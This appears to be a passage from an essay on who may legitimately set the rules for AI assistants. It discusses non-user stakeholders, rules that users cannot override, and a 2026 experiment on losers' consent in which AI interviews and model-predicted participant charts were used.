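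Only users can change an assistant's settings, but Bachmann and colleagues count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public. The contractor accused in a hospital assistant's briefing can't adjust how cautiously the assistant words the accusation. A voter who objects to assistants writing political messages aimed at people like her can forbid her own assistant to write them, but she will still receive those written by other people's assistants. The company would have to ask Ines's brother to accept the role first, as OpenAI does with its trusted contacts.

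There are also rules that no user should be able to switch off. Someone who thinks an assistant should explain how to build a bomb can't have a version that does, because other people would bear the risk. The company owes him a reason that doesn't depend on his being outnumbered, and other people's safety is a good one. When a rule has to be the same for everyone and the reasons on each side are more evenly balanced, a company could use a procedure like Dong and colleagues' to rule out options that a sizeable minority finds intolerable, but it would still have to defend its choice among the remaining options.

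### Accepting a decision that went the other way

People who lose a vote may accept the result anyway, which political scientists call losers' consent. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) tested whether hearing about other people's lives makes this more likely. In the study, 181 American crowd-workers voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring, and a strong preference for domestic applicants over foreign ones.

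The researchers assigned people to one of four conditions: an interview, a chart of other participants, both, or neither. In the interview, people talked with an AI for about 45 minutes about their experiences and beliefs. The chart placed other participants by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. People who saw it had to open three profiles from across the range, where they could read about each person's life and hear clips of their voice. Everyone then saw a decision and answered questions about it.

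The chart raised people's understanding of the decisions by 0.77 standard deviations and their trust in them by 0.71. Its effect on their willingness to comply was smaller and less certain, at 0.34 (90% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64), and it had no measurable effect on their support for the policies. The interview made people feel more heard, but the chart raised trust by only about 0.18 among those who had been interviewed. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people had put more into the process and were more upset by the result.

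The comparison may overstate the chart's benefit, because people who saw neither the chart nor the interviewer had almost no information to judge by. One of them doubted that the other participants were real. A plain table of votes with a short explanation might have produced some of the same improvement, but the experiment didn't include one.

The decisions were also simulated. The researchers made every decision go against the participant, however she had voted, because people examine fairness most closely when they lose. They also chose which profiles to display so that the crowd would seem to favour the announced result. This was a sensible way to study losers, but it means trust rose in decisions that nobody's vote had influenced. The chart made these decisions more legitimate if legitimacy is whatever an audience recognises as rightful, as on Weber's view, but it couldn't have affected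 legitimacy in the sense of a right to decide.

A company could use the same method for its alert. It could play Ines recordings of users whose families reached them in time, and she might come to respect the people who voted yes and trust the company more. But her brother would be just as dangerous, so her trust would not justify the alert. A rule can also be justified without everyone accepting it, as with a rule against explaining how to make bombs, which some people will never accept.

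Hearing from the other side is still valuable, as long as the company doesn't treat the resulting goodwill as permission. In interviews afterwards, one participant wanted a sentence or two explaining why a proposal had failed, and some wanted to be able to revise the proposals. Being able to revise them would help Ines more than any recording, because she could tell the company about people in her position before it switched the alert on.
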